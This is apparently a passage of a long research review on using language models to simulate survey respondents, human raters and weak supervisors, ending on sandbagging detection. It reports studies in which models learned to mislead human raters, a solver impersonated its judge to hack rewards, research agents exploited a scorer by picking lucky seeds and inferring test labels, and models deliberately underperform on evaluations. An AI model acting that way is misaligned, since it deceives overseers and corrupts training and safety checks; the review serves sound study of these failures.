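More information about a person didn't improve predictions in the economic games. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Across five games, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulations leaned more than people did towards the choice that earns the most money, and the interviews didn't reduce this. Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency in their twins, which they call hyper-rationality.

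### Predicting experiments or remembering them

Researchers can also use simulated respondents in experiments that compare groups given different messages or instructions. The largest reported success of this kind comes from a 2024 preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer on predicting treatment effects in 70 US experiments. Peng and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can correctly predict the direction of such effects.

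The size of an effect is harder to simulate. Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with both people and simulations. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, though five experiments are very few for a correlation. But the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones, even when the simulations used both the interview and the survey. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned an experiment from such a simulation could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

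A model may also predict an experiment well because it has read about the result. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option that applies if they do nothing. The twins showed it strongly in a famous scenario about organ donation but not in a less familiar one about green energy, while the real participants showed the opposite pattern.

Peng and colleagues found something similar when they tested a way to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Earlier research had found that asking people to think about accuracy makes them favor true political headlines over false ones when deciding what to share. Peng and colleagues tried this on 1,003 people and their AI twins, using headlines chosen to be entertaining, such as a false report of a singing spider and a true one about a stolen gold toilet. Judging the accuracy of other headlines first did not reliably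 change people's preference for sharing true stories over false ones, but it increased the twins' preference by 0.61 points on a six-point scale.

Unlike the people, the twins behaved as the published research would predict. The researchers suggest that people share such stories for fun, a motive the twins lack. Whatever the reason, a social media company that relied on the twins would have adopted a remedy that didn't work on the people they represented.

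### Which questions are most exposed

Excess knowledge distorts simulated answers most when a question has a correct answer. There is direct evidence of this in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Telling the model to guess didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving it a long record of the person's own answers. A simulated sample is therefore a poor way to find out how many people understand a tax rule, know what a fee covers or can name their representative.

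Questions about whether people have heard of something are nearly as difficult. A model will deny knowing an item if the prompt tells it to, but then the researcher has supplied the answer. When Lee and colleagues told the models only that the person knew little about the subject, the models claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items and 4.9% of the unfavourable ones. Without human data, we can't tell whether those rates are too high or too low.

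Ratings of unfamiliar products, chemicals and organisations come next, especially when the question is about something documented, such as safety. Some policy questions probably belong here too, even if they sound like matters of opinion. A model asked whether a rent cap would reduce homelessness, for example, can draw on research that most respondents have never seen. Choices whose best option can be calculated are also at risk, as are reactions to well-known experiments.

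A model's extra knowledge matters much less for questions about religion, family or confidence in familiar institutions, because real respondents already know what they think and outside facts add little. Park's simulations predicted answers to these questions well. The bigger concern with these questions is that simulated people are too similar to one another.

The risk also depends on who the respondents are. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Park's work, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points for simulations based on demographics and 2.7 for those based on the interview and survey, so better information about each person can reduce the gap. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cautions against replacing real surveys with simulated ones, particularly for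 groups that rarely appear in the training data.

Researchers who simulate respondents anyway can add invented items to the questionnaire, as Lee and colleagues recommend, and compare the model's answers about real and invented items for each type of question. This would show where the model treats real items differently from invented ones. Researchers would still have to survey real people to find out whether they do the same.

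## Can simulated raters replace human raters in training?

A simulated rater is a model that judges outputs in place of a person. Its mistakes can do more lasting harm than those of simulated survey respondents, because developers use its judgements to train other models. Mistakes in a simulated survey misinform the people who read it.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human ratings. People rank several answers to the same request. The developer combines the rankings and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. If a model supplies the ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

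In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) use a standard formula to turn comparisons into scores:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the reward model's scores for the two should differ by 0.85. The reward model learns whatever predicts the ratings, including things that have little to do with quality, such as length. The human raters in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time. When the researchers drew 16 answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570.

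A simulated rater can have two different jobs. One is to judge well, so that the trained model becomes as good as possible. The other is to judge as particular people would, so that a developer can cheaply find out what would happen if those people did the rating. Extra knowledge helps with the first job but interferes with the second, because a rater imitating a hurried student has to approve the faulty program that the student would approve. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a similar tension between matching human feedback and avoiding its systematic biases.

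### Why a small difference in error rates matters

Suppose that people pass a flawed answer 30% of the time and a simulated rater passes one 5% of the time. A model writes eight flawed answers to a question. If the rater's errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

where p is the rate at which the rater passes flawed answers. This gives 94% for people and 34% for the simulated rater. Training resembles this situation, since the model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. A developer who tested a training method with the simulated rater would therefore greatly underestimate how often human raters would reward a flawed answer.

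Real errors aren't independent, because some questions are harder to check than others. Suppose people pass 60% of flawed answers on half the questions and none on the other half. The average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of eight passes falls to 50%. If the simulated rater's errors cluster in the same way, at 10% and zero, the chance is 28%. In the extreme case, where a rater passes either all eight answers or none, the chances are 30% for people and 5% for the simulated rater. The simulated rater understates the problem in all these cases, by an amount that depends on the clustering. Clustering also makes a rater's mistakes easier to exploit, because on the harder half of the questions, at least one of the eight flawed answers would get past human raters more than 99% of the time.

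The example counts only flawed answers that pass, which are usually more harmful than good answers that fail. Passing a flawed answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing a good answer only withholds a reward (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

### Adding noise to simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues wanted to use simulated raters to predict which training methods work best with human feedback. They first tried GPT-4 with a single prompt, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

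But GPT-4 was much too consistent. A single human rating differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The researchers therefore created 13 simulated raters from three models and various prompts, and randomly reversed 25% of their ratings.

This changed the results of longer training. With human ratings, the models improved at first and then got worse, even as their reward-model scores kept rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the reward model is an imperfect estimate of what people want. The 13 noisy raters reproduced it but GPT-4 alone did not, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have concluded that it was safe to keep training. The researchers suggest that inconsistent ratings make the reward model less accurate and so easier to exploit.

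They also had people compare some of the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the training ratings | Ratings that differ from the majority | Over-optimisation | Human raters prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% of ratings reversed | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

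Before this training, people preferred the model's answers 44% of the time, so training with the more realistic raters produced no improvement, while training with the less realistic GPT-4 did. The noisy raters predicted very well how training methods would rank with human feedback. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when only the models the researchers trained themselves were included.

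Like the random mistakes that Balog and Bakken gave their simulated pupils, these reversals imitate human error only crudely, because they are as likely on easy comparisons as on hard ones. *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated raters shared people's preference for long answers and lists, but the paper didn't test whether they missed the same factual errors as people.

Later work suggests that better models won't produce realistic disagreement by themselves. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that reasoning trained on tasks with checkable answers made models worse at predicting how human raters would disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that even a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent raters, which severely limited its ability to reproduce human disagreement.

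### How training teaches models to get past human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model changes how often people accept its flawed answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

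The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a simulated rater. They first watched people check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The simulated rater therefore approved any program that passed the two easiest of the available tests, which numbered 34 on average.

This simulated rater, which runs only two easy tests, gave verdicts that correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. People's verdicts correlated with whether the program was actually correct at only 0.49, so a perfect judge of programs would have simulated these raters less accurately than the two easy tests did. The simulated rater also has no extra knowledge to ignore, because it never runs the harder tests.

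The table shows how often people approved wrong answers before and after the training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about texts, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about texts, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its human evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

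People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. Training itself wasn't the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The 29.6% is close to the 30% in the example above, but the rate in that example is fixed, while here it rose by 18 points during training. A simulated rater that matches people's error rate on the original model's answers may be far off by the end of training.

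### Weaker models as stand-ins for human judges

People may soon have to judge the work of models that know much more than they do. To study this in advance, researchers let a weaker model judge a stronger one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup to compare debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions. In debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, one copy argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

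The weaker judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate clearly helped them more than answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On other questions it helped little or not at all. The researchers list the lack of human judges as a limitation and say they are uncertain whether people could follow the arguments of a far more capable model.

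Two years later, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used such judgements for training. They rewarded a Gemini model, the solver, for maths solutions that a weaker Gemini model, the judge, accepted. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver's reward kept rising, but after a while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

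The researchers then added a critic, whose reward was high when the solver's was low. This kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%. Adding the critic worked only with a word limit, because without one the critic won by writing at length.

The experiment is good evidence about models judging other models, a setup developers may well use to train future systems. It is weaker evidence about people, who would probably notice a solution that contained a fake verdict. The researchers caution that human oversight may fail in different ways.

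Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with simulated ones in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies. Some of the human judges had a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 similar beliefs through its prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The table shows how often judges with a mistaken belief chose the true statement.

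| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 13% | 8% |
| People, consultancy | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 11% | 21% |

Choosing a method based on the simulation would mean choosing the wrong one for these judges. Debate helped people and consultancy didn't, while for Claude it was the other way round. The human groups were small, with 45 people for debate and 32 for consultancy, and neither group's change in accuracy was statistically significant. But across all 92 people who read a debate and gave their verdict alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant increase.

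The effect of debate also depends on the model. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when the prompt gave it a mistaken belief, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6% with the same kind of prompt. One likely reason is that a model doesn't hold a belief stated in a prompt the way a person holds a belief. Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% of the questions right without the prompt and before any debate, so it may have treated the mistaken belief as an instruction to follow regardless of what the debaters argued.

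### Comparing raters item by item

Studies that compare individual ratings show that models can be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and human raters judged the same answers to legal questions and agreed on 88% of them. The model rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were correct but vague, and accepted 3% of the answers that people rejected. The human raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents in front of them, so they were much better placed to judge than ordinary raters.

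*CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested two simulated raters on answers to riddles from many communities. The raters agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But among answers that people had rejected, both raters accepted 9.0% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

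People can also judge better than models. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether raters notice when an assistant underuses what it knows about a user. Two human annotators caught 94% of these errors, while the best model caught 64%. So the 5% and 30% in the example could easily be reversed on tasks that depend on understanding what someone wants.

A high correlation with human scores can hide such differences. In *EuroExec* (2026), a simulated rater scored answers about business decisions, and its scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than different people's scores did with each other. But it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this wider spread contributed to the high correlation. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 simulated raters had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of them also passed a stricter test of agreement on individual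 items.

Adding more simulated raters doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten simulated raters. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was higher still among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

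Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one automatic judge confidently disagreed with the human label. Three language models agreed with the judge in 218 of 252 verdicts, while about 121 were expected. But where several people had rated the same item, they nearly always disagreed with one another.

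Shared errors are a particular problem in training because the model being trained may make them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that simulated raters often accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one. A rater that accepts 5% of flawed answers on average may therefore accept a much larger share of those written by a closely related model.

### When a simulated rater is good enough

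The most obvious argument for simulated raters is that they cost less. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons and $6 for 1,000 simulated ones. Simulated raters can also rate every answer during training, which would be impractical for people.

Consistency is a weaker reason to replace human raters with simulated ones than it seems. GPT-4's ratings in *AlpacaFarm* were more consistent than people's, but *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that some simulated raters contradict themselves when given the same item again. Models also tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position and text resembling their own, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). A consistent preference for long answers doesn't cancel out over many ratings, so a model trained on them will learn to write long answers.

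The best argument for replacing human raters with simulated ones is expertise. A rater that recognises a faulty program is more useful for training than a student who approves it, even though the student is more typical of people. When a task requires knowledge, I see no reason to make a simulated rater ignorant unless the aim is to study human raters.

These two uses need different checks. If the rater's job is to judge well, developers should compare the simulated rater with experts who have enough time, and separately examine the flawed answers it approves. *CLExEval* (2026) takes 142 medical answers that human experts had marked as clear failures and counts how often simulated raters approve them despite having the correct diagnosis. With that many answers, a measured approval rate of 5% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 30%.

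A simulated rater meant to replace ordinary raters should be compared with the kind of people who would do the real rating, working with the same time limits and tools, rather than with experts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) has a suitable design, in which 19 undergraduates and three models rate answers to the same 40 maths questions. The simulated rater should accept about as many flawed answers as the people do, and mostly the same ones. It should also agree with a person about as much as two people agree with each other.

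To learn how much rating errors cluster, developers need people to rate several flawed answers to the same question. With eight such answers, developers can measure directly how often people accept at least one. Forty questions with one answer each would still not show this clustering.

People also need to rate new answers as training proceeds. The test should include a simulated rater that was not used in the training, to see whether its approval of wrong answers rises as much as people's does. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, its approval rate for wrong programs would have had to rise from about 30% to 48%. A simulated rater that approved 5% of them throughout might be excellent at judging programs, but its ratings would not have shown that people were being misled.

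## What happens when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor?

Human raters' errors are likely to matter more as models become more capable than the people rating them, since nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code. Developers hope that a strong model trained on flawed labels will learn what the supervisor meant to reward, without the errors. A model that faithfully simulates its supervisor would fail at this because it would reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as a model simulating a pupil is supposed to do.

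Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. They then had it label new examples, with many errors, and trained a much larger model on those labels. This is weak-to-strong training. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling, or how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered:

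gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or two thirds. A student that perfectly imitated the supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of it. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling model 90%, one extra percentage point for the student raises the share recovered by 50 percentage points.

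We have reason to expect a strong model to do more than imitate its weaker supervisor. A model that can write complicated programs has probably already learned to tell good programs from bad ones. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate that the supervisor wants correct programs, and labels with some errors may be enough for that.

### The results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

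| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Higher | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some closely matched pairs | Lower | Going through models of intermediate size |
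| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | First training on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

For the language questions, the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if the label contradicts it. This helped most when the student was much stronger than the supervisor and could slightly hurt performance when the gap was smaller. For chess, they used a chain of models, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one.

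No method worked on every task. These models are now old, but the poor result on preferences is still a warning because reward models perform this same task.

### How many of the supervisor's errors the student copies

In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. On yes-or-no questions, this can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 75%. Even if the student accepts every correct label, it must also repeat the supervisor's errors on another 15% of the questions.

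Goel and colleagues later measured how often students copied the supervisor's errors, using 15 of the same tasks and 12 pairs of smaller models. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time. They repeated the supervisor's error in the other 28.1% of cases, although the ceiling model's correct answers show that they could have learned the right answer.

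More training can make a strong student copy more of its supervisor's errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues found that its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for preferences and 15 more for language questions, but they could find the peak only by checking against correct labels. With unlimited data, they expect plain training to end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. This follows from the prediction-loss argument, at least for errors that the student can predict from the question.

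Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when training data is limited.

In much of the theory, too, the student succeeds because something hinders it from copying its supervisor. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a framework in which the student does better because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations rely on the student having more capacity than its supervisor, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or too little training to absorb all the errors.

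Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what gets through for students that are linear in the labels. In the simplest case, the student's average squared error is

student's error = error with correct labels + part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how accurate its student will be. Li and Cai also prove that weak labels and unlimited unlabelled examples aren't generally enough to tell which case applies, so someone has to supply a few correct labels.

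*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for pretrained models. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's systematic error.

A student that copies its supervisor's errors can still represent the right answers internally. Burns and colleagues trained students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear probe on their internal activations. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a probe on the model before weak training and 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. It was also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers, so, as with Maia-2 at a low rating, the internal state contained information that the output did not use.

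### Stronger results and a failure to transfer

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B and found consistent gains over the supervisor on 21 language datasets. Most of its attempts to improve the method failed. Only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. These averages imply that the students recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models. The students gained most on tasks where their errors initially differed from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Differences in accuracy explain part of this correlation, which falls to −0.35 after controlling for them. The students also correctly answered 42.2% of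 the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the supervisor seems to have taught the students something new as well as drawing out what they already knew.

By far the highest figure comes from AI agents that worked on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

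One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, looks for a pattern in the student's internal activations that behaves like truth. It gives less weight to labels that conflict with this pattern, then favours versions of the student whose preference stays the same when the order of the two answers is swapped. The method relies heavily on the student's existing knowledge and uses the weak labels partly to decide which end of the pattern means "true".

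The 97% is probably a poor guide to other tasks. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this to select lucky random seeds and even to work out individual test labels. When the researchers tried two of the methods on maths and code, one worked on both but the other failed on code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to weak preference signals from the base model and think a better way of asking for its preferences might help.

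Other methods also try to identify which labels are reliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student's own answers on questions it appears able to answer, and *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to judge labels from internal activations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. It usually gave the best supervisor the most weight, without any information about their accuracy.

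Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without the supervisor. They searched for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model had no information about this preference. A weak supervisor may therefore still be necessary to show the student which task to do, even if the student is better at it.

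### Reporting what a person would believe

The successful methods depend on getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training on human judgements might not achieve this. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would look good too, but to predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent that the diamond is gone.

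The developers therefore add a component, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator reads what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

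If people are right about every training case, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ only later, when a plan fools the camera in a way no person would notice. The translator then reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

When training rewards agreement with human labels, mistakes in those labels favour the simulator over the translator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, an ideal simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while an ideal translator matches only 990.

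If the labels contain no mistakes, the outcome may depend on which reporter is simpler or needs less computation. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to find the AI's equivalents of a few human concepts. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator as long as the AI's picture of the world is fairly small and close to ours. If that picture becomes very large or strange, the translation gets longer while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler solution.

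A penalty on computation favours the translator when the training cases require a lot of reasoning, because the translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached. It favours the simulator when people's conclusions are easy to work out from the video and searching the AI's own picture takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues think training on carefully chosen difficult cases is one of the more promising directions, but they haven't shown that it would be enough.

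Better labels also help only up to a point. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case correctly, even though an observer would be fooled. Such labels penalise a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough human investigator would still fit the labels, and it would miss tampering based on physics that no human understands.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state. A human simulator could meet this requirement by using the state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations a person would consider possible given the video.

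These arguments are about whether a training method could ever fail, so they don't establish how likely failure is. Mallen and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in models they trained to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers, even on questions harder than those it was trained on. A separate detector assigned a higher anomaly score to an untruthful case than to a truthful one about 95% of the time. However, the models had also learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a different name. A model trained only on flawed human judgements would have no such examples to show it when to answer correctly.

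### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

Burns and colleagues suspect that future models will be more prone to imitating their supervisors than the students in their experiments were. A language model learns to predict human writing from the start of its training, but it gets far less practice at predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. Their finding that larger students copy fewer errors might therefore reverse when the supervisor is a person.

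Small models and people also find different things difficult, as the results on medical exam questions showed. Burns and colleagues likewise caution that chess puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. When they asked GPT-4 to rank questions by difficulty, its ranking matched human difficulty levels fairly well in maths but agreed poorly with small models' confidence on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rank long questions as harder, but the extra context may have made them easier for the small models.

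How well a student does depends as much on the kind of errors its supervisor makes as on the number. Suppose two supervisors are each right 70% of the time. The first makes random errors on 30% of the questions of every kind. A student that learns these frequencies and always gives the more likely answer will be right every time. A chess program can outplay the people it imitates in the same way, by choosing their most common move. The second supervisor is always wrong about long questions, which make up 30% of the total, and always right about the rest. A student that learns this pattern will also score 70%. If the ceiling is 100%, the first student recovers the whole gap between its supervisor's score and the ceiling, while the second recovers none of it.

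Human raters make both kinds of error. A strong student could average out much of the disagreement among the raters in *AlpacaFarm*, but not their general preference for longer answers. The people who checked programs for Wen, Zhong and colleagues were also predictable, and a strong model could easily learn the two-test rule that imitated them.

The small-model experiments may also have been easier because the large models had probably read human answers to similar questions. Future models might have abilities that no text in their training data demonstrates, and these could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had never seen labels for the objects in pictures. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The better of two students reached 64.2%, which recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling of 74.9%.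 Weak labels can evidently bring out some abilities that a model never saw demonstrated.

Few of these experiments used people as the supervisors. In their work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right on 60% of the test questions, while the model reached 80% when given correct labels or its own unsupervised ones. The model did worse when given human labels as examples. Only 53.8% of those labels were right, barely better than a coin toss, so the model may have learned little about the task from them. That could explain the worse results, although they also look like the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared.

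### Changing the type of error

Defenders of the small-model method can reply that the supervisor's errors don't have to come from a small model, because researchers can take correct labels and introduce whatever errors they want to study. Burns and colleagues did this for several language tasks, keeping the number of errors equal to the small model's. They changed labels at random in one version, on the longest questions in another, and in others on questions where the ceiling model's confidence was very high or very low.

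The amount of the gap that students recovered varied greatly between these versions. Students learned to copy errors based on question length much faster than they learned to copy a small model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. A separate test added random errors to labels that the student could imitate perfectly. The student removed most of the random errors but kept the predictable ones, finishing close to the original supervisor's accuracy.

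They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that began "I think this is" and gave the supervisor's answer. Plain training then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. Training with the confidence term recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%. A method that does very well with a small model as the supervisor can fail almost completely when the supervisor's answers are easy to predict.

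An answer printed in the question is easier to copy than any human error, so I would treat it as the worst case and random errors as the best. Human supervision probably falls between the two. To find out where, researchers could have people label questions with known answers under realistic time limits. They could then train one student model on those labels, another on labels with the same number of random errors, and a third on equally accurate labels from a small model. If the first student did much worse than the third, experiments with small models would overestimate how well students learn from human supervision. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which children of about eight would supervise the strongest available models.

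## Can evaluators tell deliberate underperformance from real weakness?

A strong model that copies its supervisor's errors looks from the outside like a model that can't do better. Evaluators face the same uncertainty whenever a model does badly on a test. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it could help with tasks such as cyberattacks, and they choose safeguards partly based on its score. A low score is reassuring only if it reflects the model's full ability.

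Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and it can look exactly like role-play. A model that gets fractions wrong because a teacher asked it to answer as a ten-year-old is doing what the teacher asked, and the teacher knows that. The model is sandbagging if it deliberately gives the same wrong answers to an evaluator who wanted its best work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing a request on safety grounds.

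An evaluator may want to know whether a model has an ability, or whether it deliberately withheld it. Evidence for one isn't always evidence for the other. For example, extra training can raise a model's score without showing why the score was low.

### Tests for faked impairment

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who fake memory loss or low intelligence to win compensation or avoid punishment. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would have only a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so the suspect almost certainly knew the right answers.

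The same reasoning works for a multiple-choice exam. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A guesser would score 12 or lower, at least three standard deviations below average, only about once in a thousand exams. A test-taker who scores 12 probably knew many of the answers and avoided them.

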